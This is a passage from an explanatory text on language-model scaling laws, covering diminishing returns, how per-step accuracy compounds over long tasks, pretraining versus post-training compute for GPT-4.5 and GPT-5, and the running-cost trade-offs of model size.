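The question format also affects how large a model must be before its progress shows. Bhagia and colleagues compared two formats. In the first, they measured the loss on the full text of each answer, and this showed progress in models of every size. In the second, they listed all the options and asked for a letter, and models scored near chance until they had several billion parameters. Both formats require the same knowledge, so the late jump must come from learning to handle the second format.

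Scoring rules don't fully explain the breaks in task performance. Krajewski and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2024), who link some breaks to particular levels of pretraining loss, below which performance starts to improve. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

For a forecast, distinguishing smooth scores from strict ones matters more than settling which jumps in performance are real. A smooth score, such as the probability of the correct answer, is better to extrapolate. The user may still need a strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, because a program with one wrong token usually doesn't run. The developer can extrapolate the smooth score and then convert the result to the strict one, though the conversion will probably be least reliable where the strict score changes fastest.

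### Two readings of diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case against scaling in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues published for compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, it grows as the twentieth root of compute. Halving the loss, from 6 nats to 3 on Kaplan and colleagues' chart, takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. The equivalent factors are 2¹³ for parameters and 2¹¹ for data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord calls this "a pretty bad scaling relationship" that happens to hold over many orders of magnitude.

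He adds that better algorithms don't change the shape of the curve. If they cut the compute needed for training to a third each year, an improvement that needed a million times as much compute still needs a million times as much, but from a smaller starting amount. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute as that model.

The factor of a million assumes that the total loss has no floor. In the main example the total can never halve, because 1.817 of the 1.974 nats are irreducible. Halving the remaining 0.157 nats takes about 49 times the compute. This makes scaling look better than a factor of a million suggests, but it doesn't refute Ord, because it lowers the loss by only 0.078 nats. The disagreement is over how much a small drop in loss is worth, and Ord allows that the financial value of better models could grow much faster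 than their measured quality.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a reason why it might. If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task (steps) |
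|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Each row adds a tenth as much accuracy as the one before and makes the task about ten times longer. The same effect applies to the easy task in the main example, where ten times the compute raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.9%. If a job consisted of steps as easy as those questions, this small gain would mean the model could complete 61 steps instead of 28.

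Compounding makes a small gain in accuracy more valuable, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve it. At high accuracy, the length of job a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. On the easy task's curve, the next tenfold increase in compute extends the job only from 61 steps to 103, and even a model at the loss floor would reach only about 290. Job length keeps growing exponentially only if the error rate keeps falling by the same factor, which a falling pretraining loss doesn't guarantee.

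The measured length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks leading models complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Later measurements by METR and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time since 2024 at between three and a little over four months. But these models also improved in ways other than size.

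To isolate the effect of size, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs neither knowledge nor planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned each common word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, so a short test would have shown little difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate for clearly longer, and the gain from added size showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. Even the best model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

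The experiment also contradicts the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the context got longer and partly because earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect of earlier mistakes by planting wrong totals in the history. Larger models handled long contexts better, but not the planted mistakes. The planted mistakes did not affect models trained to reason at length before answering.

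On a version of the task with many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning version, added over 100. For long tasks, letting a model reason can therefore help more than making it bigger. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. The formula also underestimates how long a task a model can complete if the model can notice and undo its mistakes.

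### Evidence from the largest models

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the clearest recent case of a model improved mainly by more pretraining. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compares it with a trend fitted to eight Llama 3 models. These models range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months, so they differ mostly in scale. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, tmychow finds that its benchmark scores fall on or above the trend.

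That supports the scaling laws, with reservations. The trend comes from another company's models, and GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4, so better data and algorithms probably also contributed to the improvement.

GPT-4.5 followed the trend but was not the best model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, did not continue the pattern of ever larger training runs.

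Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to changes in post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for reaching correct answers, then made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, developers could get the same performance from roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

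Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more compute for each one, suitable training problems take time to collect, and competitors were catching up. On this account, GPT-5 shows that another use of compute had a higher return at the time, but it is weak evidence about whether pretraining still works.

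Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders have little data for checking such forecasts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* already withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. These figures are mostly undisclosed for the closed models of 2026, and estimates of them are too rough to test a scaling exponent.

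*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that performance varies widely among models with similar pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the score that a developer can attain with a given amount of compute and good post-training, rather than the average score. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

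Extra computation at answer time makes comparisons harder still. A model that writes out long reasoning or tries a problem several times scores higher with the same parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found that allowing more attempts at a programming problem raised the pass rate along a predictable curve, with larger gains for models with more training compute. All of these effects influence a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index can rise with training compute for years without showing how much of the rise came from that compute. To measure what a larger model adds, a developer has to compare models of different sizes with the same data, post-training and computation at answer time.

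### The cost of running a larger model

A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. The forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the compute for every token the model reads or writes. Reasoning models multiply the compute per answer because they produce many more tokens.

Many developers therefore train a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal ratio suggests. The table shows this trade-off in the main example, using three models for which the refitted Chinchilla equation predicts the same loss of 1.974 nats.

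| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2× | 35 billion |

Halving the model takes 30% more training compute, which the savings from running a smaller model offset once users have processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in a little over eight months. Halving the model again is much harder to justify, because training needs eight times as much text. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would bring the loss down to 1.974. The equation is also less certain to hold for the lower rows, which have about 100 and 1,700 tokens per parameter.

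Real models are trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The two target models of Bhagia and colleagues were trained on about 570 and 380. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* reports that the trend towards larger leading models reversed in 2023, and gives the surge in use after ChatGPT and GPT-4 as one of the main reasons. Before then, developers had mostly tried to minimise the training compute needed to reach a given ability, which favours larger models as budgets grow.

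Prices give a rough idea of how much more a larger model costs. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. That is 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output, but prices also reflect profit margins and demand, so these ratios don't measure the difference in parameters.

A cheaper learning algorithm doesn't change any of this, because it lowers the cost of training and leaves the forward pass as it was. Suppose a perfect replacement for backpropagation cuts training compute to a third. The developer in the main example could use the saving in three ways:

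| Use of the saving | Parameters | Tokens | Gain (nats) | Running cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 70 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.025 | 1× |
| Balanced growth | 121 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.028 | 1.7× |
| More parameters | 210 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.026 | 3× |

The three gains are almost the same, but the running costs differ. If enough training text is available, keeping the model at 70 billion parameters gives up only 0.003 nats compared with balanced growth and avoids making every answer cost 70% more. A larger model makes sense when new text is scarce, when relatively few people will use the model, or when a loss difference of 0.003 nats noticeably affects performance at that point on the task's curve.

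Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, lets a developer avoid the choice by training both and releasing only the small one. Epoch AI mentions this as a reason to doubt that running costs alone explain GPT-5's smaller training budget, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model instead. The large model is then worth its cost only if it improves the small one enough, so the developer should measure the gain on the small model that users will get.
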